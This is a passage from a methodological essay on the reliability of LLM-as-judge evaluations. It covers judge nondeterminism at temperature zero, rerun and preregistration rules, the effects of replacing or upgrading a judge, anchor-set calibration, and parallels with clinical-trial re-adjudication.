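Running both models before the shutdown lets the researcher repeat items on F and measure how often its answers to the same item differ. F's stored answers can be compared with F2's at any time, but without repeats the researcher could mistake ordinary variation for a difference between the models. When Cacioli compared the two Llama versions using one answer per question, a quarter of the apparent changes were not reliable by the paper's own test, and the comparison missed 42% of the changes found using ten answers per question.

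An overlap run describes the difference between two models but can't justify pooling their scores. Suppose F and F2 get the same number of F's 250 items right, but on 20% of the items only one of them is right. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2/250), or 2.8 points, so the true difference could still be more than five points in either direction.

The full rerun gives the substitute the same test as the other models. It should also use the same settings, because otherwise the researcher can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the changed settings. Ku and Siddiqui had this problem with a new model and a longer token limit. If the new model doesn't accept one of the old settings, the researcher should report that with the results.

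A limit of two substitutions leaves four of the six original models, or 67%, just above PISA's minimum of 65%. Any limit is arbitrary, but without one a study could finish with none of the models in its plan. Once the researcher has reached the limit, any other models that are lost are not replaced.

Reporting results with and without the substitute shows how much the substitution changed them. Models A to E average 69.2%. Adding F at its partial score of 60% gives 67.7%, while adding F2 at 79% gives 70.8%. Replacing F with F2 therefore raised the average by about three points, which someone who saw only the last figure would not know.

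### When to leave the place empty

A plan should forbid substitution when the question is about particular models, as the plan for the essay-marking audit did. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro as judges, but the platform retired the older model during the study. Ayyagari dropped that comparison rather than replace the model, and kept a similar one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

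If a company or regulator is testing a particular product and that product becomes unavailable, good results from its successor are evidence only about the successor. A study of a service's reliability should not replace a lost model either, because the loss is one of the study's results.

In the invented study, the plan would therefore bar substitutes for A and B and allow them only for C to F.

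## Running the same judge again

Even if every model stays available, the scores can change when a researcher runs the judge again. In the invented study, the first pass put A ahead by 312 to 308, and the second put B ahead by 311 to 309. Researchers usually try to prevent this by fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero. According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), earlier studies found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1. The few verdicts that still change at temperature 0 can decide a close comparison.

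### Why a pinned judge still varies

A language model writes one token at a time. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should always produce the same reply. In practice the probabilities vary slightly, because computers round their results, which makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

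Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. A server that receives the same batch twice will normally return the same results. But users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the replies they get vary for no visible reason.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.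 LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, a program for running open models. One test produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in the normal mode, while every test in the deterministic mode produced only one.

Rounding changes the reply only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once two runs choose different tokens, they continue from different text, and a long chain of reasoning can end in a different answer.

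Yuan and colleagues tested four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with 1 point on a 500-question test. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation.

The size of the variation also depends on the model's confidence. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge's verdict is therefore likely to stay the same on clearly right or wrong answers and change mainly on borderline ones.

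### What outsiders can tell about hosted judges

Those experiments used open models on hardware the researchers controlled. Most judges run on a provider's servers, where researchers can show that the output varies but have to infer the cause. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the token probabilities it returned kept fluctuating. They attribute such fluctuations to batching and to requests reaching different processors, which are both likely explanations.

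Another possible cause is that many large models send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, and the choice can depend on which other requests are in the batch. A provider can also change the hardware or software behind a fixed model name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes detected on hosted models within 23 days.

### Ten reruns of four judges

Ayyagari measured how often hosted judges change their verdicts at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge, and the other three were Claude models, all running on Google's cloud platform. Each judge marked each benchmark ten times, using stored answers from ten models, so any change between runs came from the judging.

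On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table gives the chance that two runs disagreed on a comparison. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the table gives the chance that two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher on an item.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first questions |
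|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two randomly chosen runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% that coin tosses would give.

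Haiku may look steadier than it is. Some providers store replies and return them when the same request comes in again, and Ayyagari did not prevent this. If Haiku returned stored replies more often than Sonnet, that would account for some of the gap between them. Stored replies would also make every flip rate in the table too low.

Gemini's flips mostly cancelled out across hundreds of prompts. The top model, top three and top five in its Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval rankings were the same in all ten runs. Lower in the rankings, two Llama models that beat the AlpacaEval reference answer 39.6% and 39.3% of the time swapped places in four runs.

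The other judges' rankings were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Haiku changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

Ayyagari also tested whether each model was reliably better than the one ranked directly below it. The test repeatedly drew a new random sample from the existing prompts, along with one of the judge's ten runs for each prompt, and counted how often the two models stayed in the same order. With Gemini as judge, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and 4 of the 9 on AlpacaEval kept their order in fewer than 95% of the samples.

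Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. On Arena-Hard, 6 pairs were unresolved when only the prompts varied, 3 when only Gemini's runs varied, and 6 when both varied. Adding the judge's variation left one more pair unresolved in one of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark and no more in the other six, so a perfectly consistent judge would have left nearly as many pairs unresolved. The exact counts apply only to these ten models, because a more varied group would be easier to separate.

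### A study that never got past testing its judge

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know whether a judge can tell from a partial solution if the final answer will be right. They first registered tests of the judge's stability. The judge failed these tests in two successive campaigns, so they never got to study their main question.

In the first campaign, another model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge read the first 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the steps and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Zhu and Zhang then repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session. For each set of four solutions, they compared the original ranking with the repeated one, and they required a median correlation of at least 0.90 across sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median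 correlation was 0.40, although the median change in the probabilities was only 0.007, within the allowed 0.03.

In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent 100 of these requests, identical to the last byte, and required 99% of the new rankings to match the originals exactly, but only 78% did. Every request had arrived, every reply was in the right format, and all the recorded details of the model were unchanged, so a check of the logs would have found nothing wrong.

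Zhu and Zhang identify three causes, one of which was a bias towards particular labels. An early version asked the judge to answer "A" or "B". When the researchers swapped which letter meant "correct", the ranking tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. They fixed this by asking each question both ways and averaging.

Another cause was that in about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was nothing to rank. The closest two solutions in a set typically differed in estimated probability by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 20 million times smaller than the median change between repeats. More repeats would not have helped much. In a simulation with up to 748,000 requests, the judge never met the 0.90 threshold in 500 attempts.

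The third cause was ordinary variation between identical requests, which an exact-match rule magnifies. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and if any two adjacent solutions swap places, the whole ranking counts as different. In the same 100 repeats, the judge kept its first choice 95% of the time and the order of a given pair 98.6% of the time. Switching to one of these measures after seeing the results would have made the judge look almost stable, but the registration did not allow it.

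In follow-up tests, Zhu and Zhang checked whether the 24-hour wait had mattered. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, and five more days of testing gave almost the same result. No provider gave fully repeatable verdicts, with same-day agreement at 88% for DeepSeek, 85% for OpenAI, 78% for Qwen and 74% for Mistral. DeepSeek returned the same system-identifying code throughout, so an unchanged code doesn't guarantee repeatable verdicts.

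They also ran an open-weight judge on their own server, using routines designed to give the same results at any batch size. The rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% of the time when it was handling eight other streams of requests. These figures exclude malformed rankings. Counting those as disagreements lowers the figures to 92.8% and 83.0%.

This is the best evidence that a busy server can cause as much variation as the hosted services showed, but it doesn't prove that load was the cause there. It also conflicts with the perfect repeatability that Thinking Machines Lab achieved with similar routines. The reason for the conflict is unclear because Zhu and Zhang tested only one model and one set-up.

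Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that the task was unusually hard. The judge had to rank near-identical solutions in exact order, while most judges compare answers that differ more or mark each answer right or wrong. For those uses, the 98.6% agreement on pairs is a better guide than the 78%.

Zhu and Zhang fixed the thresholds before measuring what any judge could achieve. If two runs on the same afternoon agree on 80% of rankings, the chance of 99 matches in 100 is practically zero. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand requests, or 2% of the 52,988 they sent, would have shown that both thresholds were unreachable. They made this estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible, since their follow-up of that size clearly showed the 80% limit and cost only about 3 yuan. They recommend using the pilot to simulate each threshold before registering it, to check that a sound judge would pass at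 least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%.

### How far a score moves when 5% of verdicts flip

Suppose the judge in the invented study marks all the answers twice, and 5% of its verdicts, or 20 of each model's 400, differ between passes. Provided the judge itself has not changed, an answer with probability p of being marked right on any pass is as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, since each change has probability p(1 − p).

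If each of 20 flips randomly adds or removes one right answer, the net change in a model's score has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 answers. On 400 items, that is about 1.1 percentage points. A's lead over B depends on 40 flips, 20 for each model, so its standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3 answers (1.6 points). A led by four answers on the first pass, so a second pass would put B ahead a little over 20% of the time.

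A researcher can also use this symmetry to check whether the judge changed between passes. If at least 18 of 20 flips went the same way, it probably did, since that would happen by chance about once in 2,500 times.

The 1.6 points combine the noise of two passes. The noise in A's lead on a single pass is 1.6/√2, or 1.1 points. Averaging several passes reduces it, but picking the pass that suits A best turns it into a bias:

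| Passes | Noise in A's lead if the researcher averages them all | Average gain in A's lead from reporting A's best pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | none |
| 2 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |

Choosing between two passes also makes A more likely to come out ahead. The earlier figure of 75% for two equally good models assumed independent passes, but here the judge repeats 95% of its verdicts. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the items, A's leads in the two passes have a correlation of 0.75. A researcher who reports whichever pass is better for A will then report A ahead about 62% of the time instead of 50%.

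Both passes used the same judge, prompt and settings, so the researcher's only remaining decision is which pass to report. This is still a forking path because the researcher makes that decision after seeing the scores.

### Fixing the passes beforehand

A preregistration should therefore state how many passes the judge will make and how the researcher will combine them. Zhu and Zhang rule out rerunning the judge until its verdicts agree, choosing to use a majority vote after seeing the results, and dropping passes that disagree with the others. Every completed pass counts unless it has a fault defined in the preregistration.

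A preregistration has to specify how the judge's passes will be combined. If the judge marks an answer right on three passes out of five, averaging gives the model 0.6 of a point, while a majority vote gives it a full point. Both methods are reasonable, but they can rank models differently. A majority vote also needs an odd number of passes or a rule for ties.

Ayyagari recommends at least five passes for any published leaderboard. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on 29 pairs of answers to estimate how many passes a majority vote needs. A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote over three passes raised this to 90%, and reaching 95% took 11 passes.

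Those figures come from tests at temperature 1, so a judge at temperature 0 should usually need fewer passes. In a smaller test at temperature 0, 2.8% of one judge's verdicts and 7.9% of the other's differed from that judge's majority verdict. Even these rates may overstate the random variation, because Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first. A judge that always preferred the first answer would appear to change its verdict half the time. More passes can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the worse answer.

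For most studies, extra items are more useful than extra passes. With one pass over 400 items and a 5% flip rate, a score near 78% has a standard error of 2.1 points. Five passes over the same items reduce that only to about 1.9 points. Judging 2,000 different items once each takes the same number of verdicts and would reduce it to 0.9 points, but the researcher would have to write the extra items and pay for the models' answers. Several passes make most sense when new items are expensive, or when the researcher only wants to compare the models on these particular items.

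The plan also needs a list of faults that justify repeating a pass, and the researcher should be able to recognise each one without looking at the scores. Ayyagari planned to stop the first run if more than 1% of verdicts were unreadable, and later runs if more than 0.5% were. Zhu and Zhang excluded a batch of 100 replies because a setting had never reached the judge and none of the replies contained a valid ranking. They excluded another day's data because two copies of their program had written to the same folder simultaneously. In both cases, they kept the faulty data on file and disclosed the error. A surprising winner, or a score that differs from the previous pass, would not count as a fault.

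The sample preregistration for Models A to F allowed one pass by the judge. A fuller entry could specify three passes and score each item by the share that marked it correct. The judge would mark all six models' answers in mixed order, so any change on the provider's servers would affect them equally. The researcher would turn off stored replies where the provider allows it, and repeat a whole pass only if more than 1% of its verdicts were unreadable or the log showed a wrong prompt or setting. The published data would include the scores from every pass, including any the researcher repeated.

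## Replacing the judge and choosing which scores count

A researcher who scores the answers a second time may have to use a different judge model or a new judging prompt, which leaves the study with two sets of scores for the same answers. If the two sets rank different models first, a researcher who chooses between them after seeing both can decide which model wins.

### Why researchers replace a pass

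Researchers usually replace a judging pass because the provider has retired the judge, the judging prompt or verdict parser was faulty, the scores did not match human marks closely enough, or a better judge has come out.

A judge's retirement is unrelated to the study's results, but the choice of its successor may depend on them if the researcher tries several judges and keeps the one whose ranking looks right. Naming the successor in the preregistration prevents this, as it does for a retired model under evaluation.

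A fault that shows up in the logs is also a sound reason to replace a judge, as it is to repeat a pass. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a possible fault that couldn't be investigated because Yang and colleagues hadn't saved the judges' raw replies. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. When their program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and when it couldn't read a later verdict, it kept the previous one. When they paired the small model Qwen3-1.7B with a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. The debate may have caused this, or the program may have misrecorded many of the first verdicts, so they rightly call the result only suggestive. With the raw replies, they could have corrected the program and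 reread the old verdicts without running the judges again.

Replacing a judge because its scores disagree with human marks need not depend on which model is ahead. The people marking the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them, and the plan should state how much agreement is enough. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge AI agents on office tasks such as writing reports and making slides. People then marked 48 of the outputs. The rank correlation between their scores and Sonnet's was 0.79 on the 24 text outputs and −0.26 on the 24 outputs that Sonnet judged from images. With so few outputs, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.2, but even 0.2 would be poor agreement.

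Switching to another judge might not have helped, because GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Sonnet's across 1,428 visual outputs. Two judges can agree closely even when at least one of them disagrees with people. Zhong and colleagues reported the problem and kept Sonnet's visual scores in their leaderboard. A minimum correlation with human ratings, set in their plan, would have determined beforehand whether to count those scores.

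The release of a better judge is the weakest of these reasons for replacing the old one. Companies release new models so often that a researcher who dislikes a result can nearly always find a newer judge, and a newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

### What an upgrade does to accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared judges from two series, using answers that people had already assessed. One series was four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They made 18 comparisons between one judge and the next in its series. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two comparisons showed a significant gain, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs of answers, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than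 2.2 points.

These tests could have missed small improvements. LLMBar has 419 pairs, and if exactly one of two judges is right on 10% of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(0.1/419), or 1.5 points. A real gain of two points would usually go undetected. The study therefore shows that a later release date is poor evidence of a better judge, but it doesn't show that the MiniMax upgrades were useless.

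The best judge also depended on the material. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on a set of general questions, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. Even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A researcher who wants to switch judges should test the old and new judges on answers from the study that humans have marked, using the same rules about order and format.

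### Origin, order and resolution

A new judge can be more accurate than the old one and still give scores that don't fit with the old ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a judge's score for an answer x as:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the answer on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the weight it gives to each criterion. The offset b is its general leniency, and g turns the total into a score on the marking scale. A new judge can change any of these:

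- **Origin.** If only b changes, the new judge is harsher or more lenient towards every answer, but the order stays the same. The researcher can calibrate, which means estimating a conversion from answers that both judges have scored and applying it to the rest.
- **Order.** If w changes, some answers swap places. Two answers that both got 6 from the old judge might get 5 and 8 from the new one, so no conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new ones. The researcher has to rescore everything or keep the old judge.
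- **Resolution.** If g becomes almost flat, good and bad answers get the same score. No conversion can recover the lost differences, so the researcher should withhold the new judge's scores.

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open-weight judges on 348 machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had already rated. They registered the study partly to test a common belief that newer judges are harsher. The table gives results for the wider pool of proposals, excluding the 48 they had set aside as anchors. Rank agreement runs from 0 (unrelated orders) to 1 (the same order).

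| Upgrade | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Rank agreement, old with new | Rank agreement of each judge with itself, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher (not significant) | 39% | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

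Two of the three upgrades made the judge clearly more lenient, so the belief doesn't hold as a general rule. Giving both versions of a judge the same list of facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap in leniency, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain it.

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update as mainly a change of origin, because the new version was more lenient towards weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Much of the turnover in its top 30% was ordinary variation between runs. Running the old version a second time replaced 24% of its selection, and switching to the new version replaced 29%.

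They classify the Gemma upgrade as a change of order. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the highest third. These shifts partly offset each other, so the average shift was only 0.11. A judge that simply used more of the scale would also mark weak work lower and strong work higher, so this pattern doesn't prove a change of order by itself. The stronger evidence is that a straight-line conversion reduced the spread of the differences between versions by less than 8%, and that the two versions agreed with each other much less than each agreed with itself. An upgrade can make a judge's scores incompatible with the old ones even when it improves the judge, as this one probably did. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the human reviewers' ratings, against 0.29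 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

Mistral Small 3.2 distinguished between proposals less well than the old Mistral judge, giving 93% of them the same score. Switching to it replaced 59% of the old selection, which isn't far from the 70% that would drop out on average if a judge scored every proposal the same and the researcher broke the ties at random. The 59% is a less reliable sign of trouble than the 93%, however. The old judge replaced 38% of its own selection between two passes, and a follow-up analysis in the same paper implies a turnover between versions of only about 34%. With 86% of pairs tied, the rule for breaking ties probably determines much of the selection.

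The new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it distinguished sound anchor proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor did. Rewording the scoring prompt reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to between 50% and 73%. On a set of 48 code reviews, the same upgrade didn't cause this collapse. The fault therefore depends on the combination of judge, prompt and task, so a researcher can't rule it out from reports of the judge's performance elsewhere.

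When a judge model is retired, its replacement may come from another company, which tends to be more disruptive than an upgrade. Across the 12 possible swaps between Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges, 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed.

### A check that takes about 200 calls

An anchor set is a fixed set of answers that both the old and the new judge score. Zhang and Yang propose using one before the new judge scores anything that matters. Their 48 anchors included 12 sound proposals and 12 with known flaws, and the whole check takes about 200 calls to the judges. The researcher works through three tests in order:

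1. Withhold the new judge if more than half of its scores are identical, or if its average scores for sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations.
2. Rescore everything, or keep the old judge, if the two judges' rank agreement is lower than each judge's agreement with itself.
3. Calibrate if the judges disagree about more than 10% of the anchors at the pass mark.

Zhang and Yang acknowledge that they formalised these thresholds after they had data from the three upgrades, so the check's success in classifying those upgrades is weak evidence that it works. They then froze the thresholds for tests 1 and 3 and applied them to two new pairs of judges, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and two tiers of DeepSeek's V4 model. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4, while the stronger DeepSeek model was more lenient than the weaker one. In both cases, the check detected no loss of resolution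 and recommended calibration.

They then tested the two GPT versions on 220 more proposals. The versions made different pass-or-fail decisions on 33% of them, compared with 12.5% of the anchors, so testing on the anchors alone had underestimated the disagreement. Calibration reduced it to 19%.

The recommendation to calibrate also conflicts with test 2, which was not among the frozen thresholds. On the anchors, the two GPT versions had a rank agreement of 0.85, while GPT-5.4 agreed with itself at 0.89 and GPT-5.5 at 0.92. The gap is small, but applied literally, the test requires rescoring. It also requires rescoring for the Qwen upgrade, Zhang and Yang's own example of a change of origin. If even judges that work properly fail this test, rescoring is the sensible default, and the anchor set is mainly useful for detecting a judge that has stopped distinguishing between answers.

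The choice of anchors also affects how well a conversion works. In a registered test, Zhang and Yang estimated a conversion for Qwen from 24 anchors and applied it to other proposals. The conversion overcorrected, turning an average gap of 0.18 standard deviations in one direction into 0.20 in the other. When they instead drew 40 proposals at random from the pool, a typical conversion removed about three-quarters of the gap. An evaluation study should therefore draw its anchors from its own answers, including some from every model and a mixture of good and bad ones.

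### Five new versions of an essay marker

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-marking audit that lost Claude Sonnet 4 partway through, also measured how much upgrades change a judge's harshness. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B marked on average 30 points above the human reference scores and Sonnet 4.6 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' marks correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in marks doesn't affect correlation, so researchers who choose judges by correlation alone won't notice that one is much harsher than another.

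The audit compared five pairs of old and new versions, and every shift was too large to be due to chance:

| Upgrade | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points lower |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points higher |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points lower |

The direction was as unpredictable as in Zhang and Yang's study, and it changed between successive versions of Sonnet. The audit's preregistered prediction was that upgrades would change a judge's harshness but not its agreement with human marks. That was wrong, as agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A researcher can therefore use a change in agreement to detect that the judge is different, but not to tell whether the new one is harsher or by how much.

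The shift can be measured directly by having both versions of the judge mark a small anchor set of essays. If the difference between the two marks has standard deviation s across essays, the average difference over n essays has a standard error of s/√n. In the audit, s ranged from 47 to 104 points, so 20 essays give a standard error of 10 to 23 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 133 points but not one of 19. In the audit's simulations, each of the four larger shifts was detected at least 86% of the time with 20 anchor essays, while detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

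Detecting a shift requires only the two judges' marks, but correcting each version to a human standard also requires human marks. Without correction, a class would appear to lose 133 points if Sonnet 4.6 re-marked essays that Sonnet 4.5 had marked. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. In a single use, the error would be within about 13 points 95% of the time.

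Calibration did much less for individual essays. With 100 anchors, it reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. Before calibration, the harsh judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, measured against the human reference at a pass mark of 600. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The audit ran these tests of monitoring and calibration after registration and labels them exploratory.

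For its leaderboard result, the audit ranked the judges by how well they agreed with human marks and tested whether correcting for harshness would change that ranking. It found no reversal larger than chance could produce. The largest was 0.029 on the agreement scale, against a threshold of 0.107, so the test could have missed any reversal smaller than about 0.11. Because the audit ranked the judges rather than the models they mark, it can't show whether a new judge would reorder the models in an evaluation study.

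*Omni-Persona* (Lee et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence. The benchmark gives models several people's pictures, voices and biographies, then asks about one person, who may not be among them. Two further judges rescored the answers of 11 models. The new rankings on the main score had correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with the original ranking, and the same model came first each time.

Part of that stability was automatic, because almost half the questions had no answer in the material, and a simple search for phrases such as "I can't decide" scored the replies to those questions whichever judge was in use. On the answerable questions, which the judges did score, the correlations were only 0.63 and 0.66. The winner stayed the same when the judge changed, but a reader interested in the mid-ranked models would need to see all three rankings.

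### A switch to save money

Researchers sometimes replace a judge that still works. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied how far the language models tested in academic papers fall behind the best ones available. They used a language model to pick out the relevant papers from 112,303 titles and abstracts and record what each had tested and concluded. They had registered GPT-5.4-mini for this work but used DeepSeek V4-Flash-Max throughout, citing cost and coverage. DeepSeek cost about 7% as much per token.

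Price is independent of the results, but GPT-5.4-mini had already made an initial classification of the papers, so readers also need to know when the switch happened and what the researchers had seen by then. Gringras and Salahshoor disclosed the change and checked it thoroughly, comparing DeepSeek's labels with those of other models on a sample of 150 papers and with labels that two people had agreed on for 231 papers. Another language model helped settle disagreements between the two people.

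Those checks show that DeepSeek read the papers reasonably well, but they don't show whether GPT-5.4-mini would have led to the same conclusions. Running both models on a random sample of, say, 2,000 papers and reporting the main results from each would have tested this for a small part of the full cost.

Their human labels did allow a useful correction. DeepSeek labelled about 42% of abstracts as making claims about AI in general instead of the specific models tested. Compared with the human labels, it caught about 76% of such abstracts and wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the others. A standard formula estimates the true share:

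true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (42 − 4.5)/(76 − 4.5), or about 52%, close to the 52.5% that Gringras and Salahshoor obtained with a related method. The same formula can correct a model's score when a judge marks answers right or wrong. The researcher should estimate the two rates separately for each model, because A's style may lead the judge to wrongly accept more of A's answers than of B's.

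### Re-adjudication in medicine

Clinical trials often have a committee of doctors decide whether each suspected stroke or heart attack meets the trial's definition. The committee does roughly the same job as a judge model. Investigators sometimes have to repeat or extend its work after publication.

The RE-LY trial, published in 2009, compared the new blood thinner dabigatran with warfarin in 18,113 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The investigators later found events that the hospitals had not reported, searched the trial's records again, and published updated results in 2010. Heart attacks were 38% more common with the higher dose of dabigatran than with warfarin in the original results (p = .048) and 27% more common in the updated ones (p = .12). The difference shrank largely because the search added "silent" heart attacks, which show up on a heart tracing but cause no obvious symptoms.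 The main finding, that the higher dose prevented more strokes than warfarin, hardly changed.

The investigators searched the records of all the treatment groups, and both sets of results remain public. Readers can therefore see that the conclusion about strokes is the same in both sets, but the difference in heart attacks is statistically significant in only one.

Critics doubted the event counts in the RECORD trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone because patients and their doctors knew who was taking the drug. At the request of the US drug regulator, researchers at Duke University repeated the original committee's review of the events and analysed them under both the original definitions and newer ones. Both analyses gave much the same result as the original trial. Using both sets of definitions separated the effect of new reviewers from the effect of new criteria. An AI researcher who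 has to change the judge and the prompt together can separate their effects by also running the new judge with the old prompt.

### One judge for the whole table

Suppose a version of the invented study rated answers from 0 to 100. The old judge gives Model A an average of 70 but is retired before it scores Model D. A new judge, which scores the same answers 5 points lower, gives D 68. A table with both scores would put A first. But if the same judge had scored both models, D would lead by three points, 68 to 65 with the new judge or 73 to 70 with the old one.

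That conversion assumes the new judge is equally harsh on every model. If it is 5 points harsher on average but only 1 point harsher on A's writing style, A would score 69 and lead after all. The researcher can check this by having the new judge score A's 400 stored answers. Scoring all six models again takes 2,400 verdicts, which is usually inexpensive because the models don't have to answer again.

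The new judge should therefore rescore every model, and no table or ranking should mix scores from different passes. If the researcher can't rescore everything, the new judge can score the same random sample of items for every model, with that smaller comparison published separately. The researcher should also publish the old pass, with its prompt and raw replies, beside the new one so that readers can check whether the change of judge altered the result.

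A study needs one primary pass on which to base its main conclusions. The researcher should name it before comparing the models' scores, because choosing afterwards can make one model look better when the two are equally good. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and A's leads under any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher who can choose among k judges has a k/(k + 1) probability of finding at least one that puts A ahead. The probability is 50% with one judge, 67% with two and 75% with three.

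The preregistration can name the primary pass for each situation:

| What happens | Primary pass |
|---|---|
| The judge retires after scoring every model | The old pass |
| The judge retires partway through | The successor's pass over all the answers |
| The logs reveal a fault in the prompt or the reading program | The corrected pass over all the answers |
| The judge fails the registered comparison with human marks | A full pass by the next judge on the registered list that meets the standard |
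| A newer or cheaper judge comes out | The old pass, with any new one as a secondary analysis |

If the plan doesn't cover a situation, a colleague who hasn't seen the models' scores can choose the primary pass and record the reason and date. That colleague can still look at the anchor results if the anchors carry no model names. Averaging two judges is also acceptable if the researcher chooses it at this stage, though it may help less than expected. Yang and colleagues found that panels of different judges were less accurate than they would have been had the judges' mistakes been independent.

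The report should then state which conclusions depend on the judge. Suppose the old judge marks 312 of Model A's answers and 308 of Model B's as correct, while the new judge marks 299 and 305. The study hasn't shown which model is better, whichever judge's scores are primary. If Model A beats Model E by more than 20 points under both judges, the researcher can report that lead with much more confidence.

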